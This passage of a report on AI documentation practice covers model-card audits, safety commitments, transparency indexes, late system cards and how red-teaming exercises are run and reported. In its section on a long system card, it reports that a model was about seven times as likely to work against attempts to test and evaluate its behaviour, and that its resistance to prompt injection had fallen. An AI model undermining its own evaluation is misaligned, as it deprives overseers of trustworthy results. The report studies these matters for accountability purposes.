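| Bhat and colleagues, 132 documents | Discusses ethics or bias: 35% | Explains how developers dealt with it: under 10% |
| Chae and colleagues, 500 models | Has a card: 99.6% | Has an acceptable use policy: 21.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues, 97,940 models | Has any description: 99.99% | Has a meaningful description: 0.22% |
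| Xu and colleagues, 26 models, linked documents included | Mentions fairness: 81% | Gives something checkable about fairness: 38% |

The rate falls in every row, though not always for the same reason. The 0.22% figure is the least reliable because the tool, rather than the developers, may have produced the placeholder descriptions.

### Why one audit finds 75.2% and another 9.76%

In audits of Hugging Face published in the same year, Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of models, while Erfan and colleagues found safety-risk assessments for 9.76%. The 65-point difference comes from the keywords, the sample and the automated extraction.

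Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words associated with twelve kinds of risk, and the 75.2% appears to be the share of models with at least one match. Some of the words are very common. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers includes anything beginning with "capabilit", and the list for environmental impact includes anything beginning with "environment". A card whose only relevant sentence is "This model has strong coding capabilities and runs in any Python environment" would match the CBRN, information security and environmental impact categories. This probably explains why 256 of the 500 models matched the CBRN category.

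Words about bias and discrimination are less likely to appear for unrelated reasons, although "bias" is also the name of a type of parameter in neural networks. They appeared for 183 of the 500 models, or 36.6%. That is a plausible low estimate of the share of these cards that discuss a risk, because a card might discuss privacy or weapons without mentioning bias. The 65% that Mamirov and colleagues found for safety evaluation can serve as a high estimate.

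The samples also differ. Chae and colleagues took the 500 most popular models, and popular models tend to have fuller cards. In Liang and colleagues' 2022 data, 39.0% of the 100 most-downloaded cards had a limitations section, compared with 17.4% of all cards. Erfan and colleagues found an even larger contrast within their sample: 28.57% of models with a licence, a declared dataset and a linked paper had a safety-risk assessment, compared with 1.33% of models with none of the three.

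Finally, the tool misses information that people can see. It reported no section on intended use or ethical considerations for any of the 97,940 models. The result for intended use can't be right, since Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found such a section in about half of the cards they read. The tool misses sections partly because developers don't use standard headings. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in 100 cards, including 97 for usage information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

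One can roughly split the 65 points by dividing the low or high estimate for the 500 popular models by 2.2, to allow for the wider sample, and attributing the rest to extraction and to the narrower definition of a "safety-risk assessment".

| Source of the difference | If 36.6% of the popular cards discuss a risk | If 65% do |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords that match irrelevant text | About 39 points | About 10 points |
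| Wider sample of models | About 20 points | About 36 points |
| Automated extraction and narrower definition | About 7 points | About 19 points |

The ratio of 2.2 is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from 2022, concerns limitations sections, and compares the top 100 cards with all cards, including those of models that hardly anyone downloads. If the true ratio is smaller, extraction accounts for more of the difference and the sample for less. But neither published figure is a good estimate of how many models have useful safety information under any plausible ratio. For popular models, between a third and two thirds of cards probably mention a risk, and fewer contain anything a user could act on.

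### Do trivial copies need a card?

One good objection to counting every model equally is that most models on Hugging Face are class exercises, abandoned tests or compressed copies of other people's work, and nobody needs a card for those. When Erfan and colleagues took their snapshot, the site had 2,942,466 public models, and only about 3% had more than 100 downloads. In 2022, the 42.8% of models with a card accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so a user was much less likely to encounter a missing card than the figures of Lang Oreamuno and colleagues might suggest.

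The objection doesn't explain the gaps in the cards of popular models. Even among the 100 most-downloaded cards in 2022, 61% had no limitations section and 53% had no evaluation section. All 50 Hugging Face models that Bhat and colleagues sampled had more than 5,000 downloads a month. Xu and colleagues chose official releases and excluded converted copies, and the cards still contained no evidence for more than half of the combinations they checked. Developers also don't seem to respond much to popularity once a model is widely used. Among the top 500, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance keywords in a card. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Qwen.

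Some derivatives also need more than a link to the original. An exact copy has the same faults as its source, but further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so the original test results may no longer apply. Under the template that Chae and colleagues propose, developers would repeat the safety tests after any significant change. Small models can also raise obvious ethical questions. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues describe one that generates tweets based on those of Mike Pence, the former US vice president, and whose card had no section on ethical considerations.

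### Accuracy, timing and use

Audits report much less about the remaining degrees. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the developers' statements were true, but they found documents that did not match each other or described the wrong model. The paper linked from the card for StarCoder2-15B gives carbon emissions only for the two smaller versions. For Code Llama, the card reports 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training nine models, while the paper reports 228.55 tonnes for twelve. Both numbers may be correct, but a reader who sees only one could easily misuse it. The cards for two older Qwen coding models link to GitHub pages that now describe Qwen3 models.

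The Qwen links show how a card can go out of date even if nobody edits it. Mamirov and colleagues also observe that major updates to a model rarely lead to changes in its documentation. A new release can also come with less information than the last. The technical reports for the first OLMo model and OLMo 2 give the models' carbon emissions, but the report for OLMo 3 does not. These audits contain little else about timing, because a snapshot can't show whether a card was there when the first users downloaded the model.

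The use of model cards is even harder to observe. Hugging Face counts how often a model is downloaded but not how many people read its card, and none of these audits traced a decision that a card changed. The closest evidence is an experiment on whether better cards increase downloads.

### Adding cards to 42 models

In November 2022, a researcher on Liang and colleagues' team who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. The models dated from 2021 or 2022 and ranked in the top 5,000 by downloads. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each, or roughly 28 hours in total. That is a modest amount of work, although a card that needs new tests could take far longer.

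The researcher added 26 cards in one week and 16 in the next. Liang and colleagues then compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. For comparison, they randomly selected 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They divided each model's downloads by its earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate, and estimated the effect as a difference in differences:

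effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in comparison models)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in traffic to the site.

In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for the models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the first batch, they rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was about zero. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this is not very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both uploads. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since the second batch had only 16 models.

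The design is better than observing that models with cards get more downloads. That pattern could arise because cards attract users, because popularity prompts developers to write cards, or because well-known organizations both write cards and attract users. Liang and colleagues added the cards themselves, so popularity could not have prompted the developers to write them. But they describe random selection only for the comparison group, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

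Even a firm result would suggest only that a card brings a developer more downloads, which might be a reason to write one. It could not show which part of the card increased downloads, though installation instructions seem more likely to attract users than a warning about bias. The experiment also did not test whether anyone used a model more safely, or whether developers write more cards when they learn that cards attract users.

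### Prompting developers to write them

Bhat and colleagues tested DocML, a tool meant to change what developers write in their documentation. It adds a panel to JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes together. The panel shows the sections of a model card beside the code, with a description of what each section should contain and links to good examples. DocML also connects parts of the card to the code they describe and warns developers about empty sections before they export the card.

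Sixteen people who had previously shared a model took part in the study, and a randomly chosen half got the tool. All 16 learned about model cards beforehand. Each received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the eight without it did. The DocML group also spent less time looking for the relevant code, but they were no better at correcting the card. By a count of the reported results, they fixed nine of the 24 planted inconsistencies, and the control group fixed ten.

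Random assignment makes this a fair test of cause in principle, but the groups were tiny. If three of the 16 people would have written about ethics anyway, there would be a 10% chance that all three landed in the DocML group. A technical fault also prevented one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a one-hour session can't show lasting effects and that it is a poor test of reminders because they had just reminded everyone about model cards.

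The eight people in the control group had just learned about model cards, but they still wrote mostly about the algorithm and its performance. This suggests that telling developers about the norm may not be enough to get them to write the ethical sections when they are also trying to finish a model. The group was small and had little time, so the result doesn't prove that the information is useless.

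## Safety reports for the most capable models

The largest developers have promised governments that they will document their models, so an auditor can compare what each company promised with what it did. Most people who upload a model to Hugging Face have never made such a promise. The largest developers also employ people to write safety reports, so they have less excuse than a hobbyist for leaving a section blank.

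### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the request of the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In brief, they promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both staff and outsiders, for dangers such as weapons development and cyberattacks
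2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
3. protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run)
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
6. report publicly on their models' capabilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
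8. apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change, and help people learn about it

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that only the sixth commitment is a promise to publish. The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best. On a strict reading, a company that released a slightly weaker model did not have to publish a report on it.

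In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. They agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

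The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they were carrying out these commitments. They exempted information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity was out of proportion to its benefit to society. The text does not mention system cards or set a deadline for reporting on a particular model, so a company could keep to the wording while publishing its test results late or publishing very little.

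### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as system cards, blog posts and policies. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. Two people independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

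The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), while Apple came last with 13.3%. Even OpenAI did not earn the points for reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses, two standard sections of a model card. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documents showing that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk the commitment lists.

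Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their other results. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total. Eleven earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each. No company earned all three, so Amazon and Google, the remaining two, earned at most two each. If they earned one each, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17%. If they earned two each, it is 10 out of 48, or 21%.

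This probably doesn't mean that 11 companies left their models unprotected, since a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. Such a company may have good reason to keep quiet, because details of a security system can help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and also point out that the commitment makes little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

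The scoring can also be too generous. Identifying AI-generated content had the highest average, 92.2%, but many companies got full marks because they make no audio or image models. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 83.9%. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a consortium run by the US government. Wang and colleagues found only seven companies with evidence that such a forum shared information about risks.

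The scores therefore measure disclosure, and how much they show about conduct depends on the commitment. The sixth commitment is to publish reports, so a company with no public report for a covered model has broken it. For the other seven, a missing document shows only that outsiders can't check whether the company kept its promise. Differences in disclosure could also explain part of the gap between large and small companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. The members may be more careful, but they can also afford more staff to document their work.

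### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by a group at Stanford University, measures disclosure more broadly. It assesses developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, on 100 yes/no indicators. These cover the data, labour and energy that go into a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Wan, Klyman and colleagues published the third edition in December 2025.

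| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 | The index team, from public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 14 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six |

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Five named the outside groups they had contracted to assess risks, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

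A low total does not necessarily mean poor safety reporting. OpenAI scored only 35 overall, but it earned three of the five points for risks and four of the five for safeguards built into the model. Anthropic, which scored 46, matched OpenAI in both categories. Neither earned more than three of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs. Companies have a reason to be secretive about data because of copyright lawsuits, and about computing power because of competition.

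IBM earned all 34 of those points. It even disclosed the cost of one model, about $10 million, of which $4 million went to processing data. So a profit-making company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But that model is small by current standards, and IBM sells mainly to businesses that want assurances about what they are buying. A company whose lead depends on a secret training method would lose more by publishing it.

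### How much of the fall was real?

Between the two editions, the index team changed the companies and most of the indicators, and fewer companies wrote their own reports. These changes may explain part of the fall from 58 to 41 in 19 months, which Wan and colleagues describe as a reversal of earlier progress.

The changed set of companies is the easiest to account for, because nine companies appear in both editions.

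| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Wrote its own report in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** | |

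These nine fell by 6.1 points on average, about a third of the headline figure. The rest of the fall comes from scoring different companies. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney), which averaged 21.5, account for 8.5 points. The departure of five developers that had scored higher in 2024 than the companies that stayed accounts for the other 2.6.

The change in who wrote the reports probably explains some of the rest. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but the index team wrote Anthropic's and Mistral's in 2025. Those two companies lost 42 points between them, while the other seven had a net loss of 13, which lowered their average from 56.0 to 54.1. A company writing its own report can include facts that outsiders could not have found, and in 2024 companies published new information relevant to 16.6 indicators on average. But Meta lost 29 points in 2025 despite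 writing its own report, and Anthropic lost only five without writing one.

The effect of the new indicators is impossible to calculate from the totals. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. Many changes made points harder to earn. A company could no longer get credit for describing its model's capability as "text generation", and calling a test reproducible now required publishing the code and prompts. Others made points easier to earn. For instance, companies had to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and could earn a point by naming a supplier that held the missing information. Scoring the 2024 disclosures on the 2025 indicators would separate the effect of stricter marking from that of greater secrecy.

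Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This comparison has the same weakness as the averages, because the index team contacted 19 companies in 2024 and 23 in 2025, including several it had not scored before. All nine companies in the table took part in 2024, and seven did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

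Companies seem to disclose more when asked. After the index team sent out its initial scores in 2025, companies clarified or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and their scores rose by 9.7 points on average. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their model weights, and Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement since Wang and colleagues' study partly to disclosures made for the index. Those companies presumably had security measures before they were scored. They released this kind of information within a few weeks of a specific request, so neither the work required nor a strong need for secrecy had kept them from disclosing it earlier.

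### The AI Safety Index

Transparency about everything from water use to prices is an indirect measure of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) focuses on dangers and the measures against them. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

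The three scorings give noticeably different pictures of the same companies.

| Company | White House commitments (end of 2024) | Transparency index (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 46 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 35 | C |
| Google | 76.7% | 41 | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | 26 | D− |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | 32 | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | 18 | F |
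| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | F |
| IBM | 53.3% | 95 | Not graded |

IBM has a middling score on the White House commitments and a nearly perfect one for transparency, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score higher on the commitments than on transparency. The scores differ because the commitments are mainly about dangerous capabilities and security, whereas the transparency index gives a third of its points to the ingredients of a model. It would therefore be a mistake to quote any one column as the overall compliance rate.

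The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy organization, and some features of its index are open to question. The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company can improve its record by answering the institute's survey, or by endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. Counting that endorsement makes the index less useful for comparing what companies endorse with what they practice.

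The grades for risk assessment are more relevant here, because the experts based them on companies' tests of their current flagship models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while the other four failed. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had described a similar gap in risk-assessment disclosure between the top three companies and the rest. The two editions are also easier to compare than those of the transparency index, because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over. Overall grades fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, and rose only for Meta.

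The 2026 edition also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. All four had agreed in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. A company can revise a threshold without formally abandoning that agreement, but each revision makes it harder to hold the company to its original promise.

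### Late and missing reports

Annual scores show little about when safety reports come out. A report published a month after the model can still help researchers, but early customers have to choose a model without it, and critics can't use it to object before the release. Four releases from 2025 show how developers explain a late or missing report.

| Model | Released | Report | What the company or its adviser offered in explanation |
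|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, OpenAI's web research agent | 2 February 2025 | System card on 25 February | The card states that OpenAI tested the product before its first launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google | 25 March 2025 | Short model card in mid-April | Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that it had done safety testing |
| GPT-4.1, from OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" |
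| Grok 4, from xAI | 9 July 2025 | Model card on 20 August | Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, wrote that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

None of these companies rejected the norm. Google and OpenAI argued that it did not apply, or did not apply yet, to the model in question. This argument is weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because "experimental" described Google's plans for the model, which the public was already using. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the release. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The commitments partly support both sides, because they require openness but set no date for it.

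OpenAI had a better case for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1. The company already had more capable reasoning models, and the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the best existing ones. Someone worried that a model could help people make biological weapons would learn more from a report on OpenAI's strongest model. But a business that puts GPT-4.1 into a customer service tool needs to know how easily users can get around its safeguards, and it can't assume that a weaker model's safeguards are harder to get around.

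The explanations for Deep Research and Grok 4 concern whether the company ran tests, not why the public had to wait for the results. If the tests came before the launch, the company only had to write up and approve the results after launch day. Three to six weeks is a long time for that when the company controls the launch date, though it may take a lot of work if staff have to check hundreds of results and remove details that would help an attacker. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish some of this information by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

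### Safety results from Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found safety results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). Nine models (1.1%) had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. China Economic Review (2026) reports these figures in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, summarizing a Reuters story.

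The 3.6% is probably worse than it would be for major models alone, because few developers anywhere published system cards in 2021 and the 857 releases from nine companies must include many small models and minor variants. Counting every upload on Hugging Face had the same problem. A count of only each company's flagship models would be more informative, as would a matching count for American developers. Without an American figure, we can't tell from the 3.6% how much worse Chinese companies are, though other evidence suggests that the leading American companies publish more. In the 2025 transparency index, Alibaba earned none of the five points for risks and DeepSeek earned one, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned three each.

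SemiAnalysis also acknowledged that companies could have run tests privately. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, did test some of these models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 the institute published safety evaluations of nine Alibaba models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, and rated nine of the 15 as medium risk. But most of its reported results are anonymous, so a customer choosing between two Qwen models could not act on them, although a regulator with access to the names could.

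Qwen3.8-27B, the popular Alibaba model whose page contains no safety results, is therefore fairly typical of Chinese models. But the Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and describes safety work by the Qwen team and a separate security team.

### Does a longer system card disclose more?

Some of Anthropic's 2026 system cards run to more than 200 pages, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had in mind one or two pages for a model card. Much of that length comes from experiments that few people would have thought to request in 2018, such as tests of whether a model tries to deceive its evaluators or sabotages research. The effort that some companies put into these reports is evidence against the claim that companies ignore documentation.

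But a long document may still leave out what readers most need, or put it where few will find it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines this problem in one of the longer cards. Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers judged how open the card was, how far outsiders could check it and whether its summary matched its results, but they did not test the models.

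Their main complaint about checking is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private evaluation methods. Others require very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't select. More documentation of these results may help readers understand them without helping to verify them.

The reviewers' other main complaint is that the card gives little prominence to unfavourable results and reports them under a reassuring headline. In a test by the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. The model had also become less protected against prompt injection and worse at handling conversations about self-harm. The reviewers considered this reporting the clearest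 case of a model being presented as better than the evidence suggested.

Whether a headline is too reassuring is partly a matter of judgment, and a ratio can be too alarming. A sevenfold increase might mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 0.1% to 0.7%, and the second would be much less worrying. But a reader who saw only the summary would not know there was an increase.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the questions or answers from a test and can inflate the model's score. Anthropic had also introduced a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. A user who got worse results might blame the prompt or conclude that the model could not do the task. There may be a security reason not to announce the safeguard each time it operates,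 since an attacker could use the announcement to find a way round it.

Anthropic's card was still better than OpenAI's and Google's in some respects. The reviewers found that it contained more information on contamination and on comparisons with other companies' models. They found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and described the problem as industry-wide.

The review relies on bad results that Anthropic published itself. If the company had released a short card with only the reassuring summary, the reviewers could not have compared it with the tests. Specialists can learn a lot from a long card if they have days to read it and earlier cards to compare it with, but a hospital manager with an hour may learn little more from 200 pages than from two. Xu and colleagues found a similar difference between busy and determined readers when they followed the links from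 model cards.

Anthropic could reduce that difference without running new tests. It could begin each card with a list of the safety results that have worsened since the previous model, with the old and new figures. It could also mark each headline result that outsiders cannot reproduce. These additions would take a page or two and make it much harder for a busy reader to miss the sevenfold increase.

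## When a red-teaming exercise counts as done

Suppose two companies each announce that an external red team tested their new chatbot before release. The first gave ten contractors an afternoon with an earlier version, asked them to make it swear, and filed their notes. The second gave biosecurity specialists six weeks with the version it planned to release, fixed the worst faults they found, and had them try again. Both announcements are true. In the GovAI survey, 98% of experts agreed that labs should commission external red teams, but any of them could have had either exercise in mind. The norm is easy to endorse partly because "red team" doesn't specify who does the testing, how long they get, which version they test or what the company does with the results.

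### Six exercises under one name

Official definitions have done little to narrow what counts as a red-teaming exercise. A US executive order of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition leaves open which flaws testers should look for, who should take part, what resources they need and what should happen to their findings.

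One study compared six red-teaming exercises that their organizers had described publicly: those for Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and one at the hacker conference DEF CON that tested various models. Some teams consisted of handpicked experts, some of crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some of language models. Crowdworkers and visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. Some testers with little time kept returning to a kind of harm that was easy to produce and didn't try the harder ones. The organizers published specific examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases.

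All six exercises found problems, and none led a developer to withhold the model. A developer that repairs a fault may have good reason to release the model, so this doesn't prove that the exercises were for show. But the developers often left out the details of their repairs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked. Feffer and colleagues also suspected that a company's own team might never recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders who would recommend it usually can't enforce it.

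Feffer and colleagues ask in their paper's subtitle whether red-teaming is a silver bullet or "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. Red-teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to miss, and companies may do more in private than they publish. But in their view, offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about safety verged on theater. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) repeats the complaint that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria, and adds that most employees who do this work have little grounding in law, history, linguistics or ethics.

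### What a claim to have red-teamed must specify

Feffer and colleagues drew up a bank of questions for people who organize these exercises. Condensed to what someone would need in order to judge a developer's claim, it comes to roughly this:

1. **System version.** Which version did the testers attack, and which safeguards were on?
2. **Harms sought.** What did the organizers ask them to look for, and in what words?
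3. **Testers.** Who were they, what did they know, and who paid them?
4. **Access and time.** What could they see and change, and for how long?
5. **Stopping rule.** Did the exercise end at a deadline, when the budget ran out, or when new attempts stopped finding faults? What result would have been unacceptable?
6. **Findings.** Who received them, what did the developer change, and did anyone test again?
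7. **Publication.** What did the developer publish, what did it withhold, and why?

A developer can complete a red-teaming exercise without publishing anything if its own records answer the first six questions. Outsiders can credit the exercise only if they can see those answers.

Exploratory exercises are a hard case because often no result would count as unacceptable. A developer might ask 20 people to look for surprising faults. This is worth doing because one example proves that a fault exists, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) exempts this kind of work from most of its criticism of red-teaming. But such an exercise can't support a claim that the model is safe, because nothing the testers found would have counted against that claim.

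The version tested matters because models keep changing until release. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI states that it gave outside testers both early checkpoints (saved snapshots) of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. That is better than giving them only early checkpoints, but readers still need to know which version each finding concerns.

The wording of the instructions matters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Some organizers told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others supplied detailed lists of harms with definitions. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

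The team then tested whether the instructions alone could change the result. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same automated attacker followed each version against five target models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time with medium-length instructions and 19.2% with long ones. They succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't, but the examples came with the original texts, so some other feature of those texts may explain the difference. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31). Both estimates are rough because they rest on three kinds of harm and five models.

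Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate published without its instructions is "uninterpretable", which is a little strong. Differences of this size could easily account for a gap of a few points between two competitors, but they couldn't hide the gap between a model that fails 2% of the time and one that fails 60% of the time. If the organizers never asked testers to look for a harm, its absence from the report is very weak evidence that the model is free of it.

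### How outside testers work now

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several reasons for inviting outside testers, including confirming the company's safety claims and protecting against blind spots. Short testing periods make both difficult. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers still tend to get days rather than weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organization, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

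Testers often have only "black-box" access, which means they can send prompts and read outputs but can't inspect the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access is at the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. The more generous arrangements it describes included some unpublished documents, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and one staff interview.

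What a red-teaming result shows depends on how much access the testers had. If a model gives a useless answer to a question about a dangerous pathogen, a black-box tester may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Testing a version without refusals helps to settle this. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access. The lowest, black-box testing with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update, while the highest, full access, is for a model with a large jump in capability. A report that named the level would be more informative than one that mentioned only "external experts".

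The stopping rule also matters because testers usually find more faults when they put in more effort. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which the AI Security Institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. The test measured capability rather than safeguards, but the same caution applies to red-teaming, where the count of faults is only a minimum if testers are still finding new ones on the last day.

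Conditions inside companies are harder to observe. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. More than half had been doing it for less than a year. The interviews pointed to organizational resistance and inertia, and to risks for vulnerable users that nobody noticed until after release. The sample was small and partly recruited through personal networks, so the study can't establish how common these problems are.

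The least visible step is what happens to the findings. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* attributes "concrete improvements" in the company's systems to testing partnerships with the American and British government institutes. Red-teaming is meant to produce such improvements, but to judge one, a reader would have to know what the testers found, what the company changed and whether the fault was still there when tested again.

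### Why attack success rates often can't be compared

Many red-teaming reports reduce their results to an attack success rate. This is usually the share of harmful requests for which the testers succeeded at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The rate can therefore vary greatly with the number of attempts per request.

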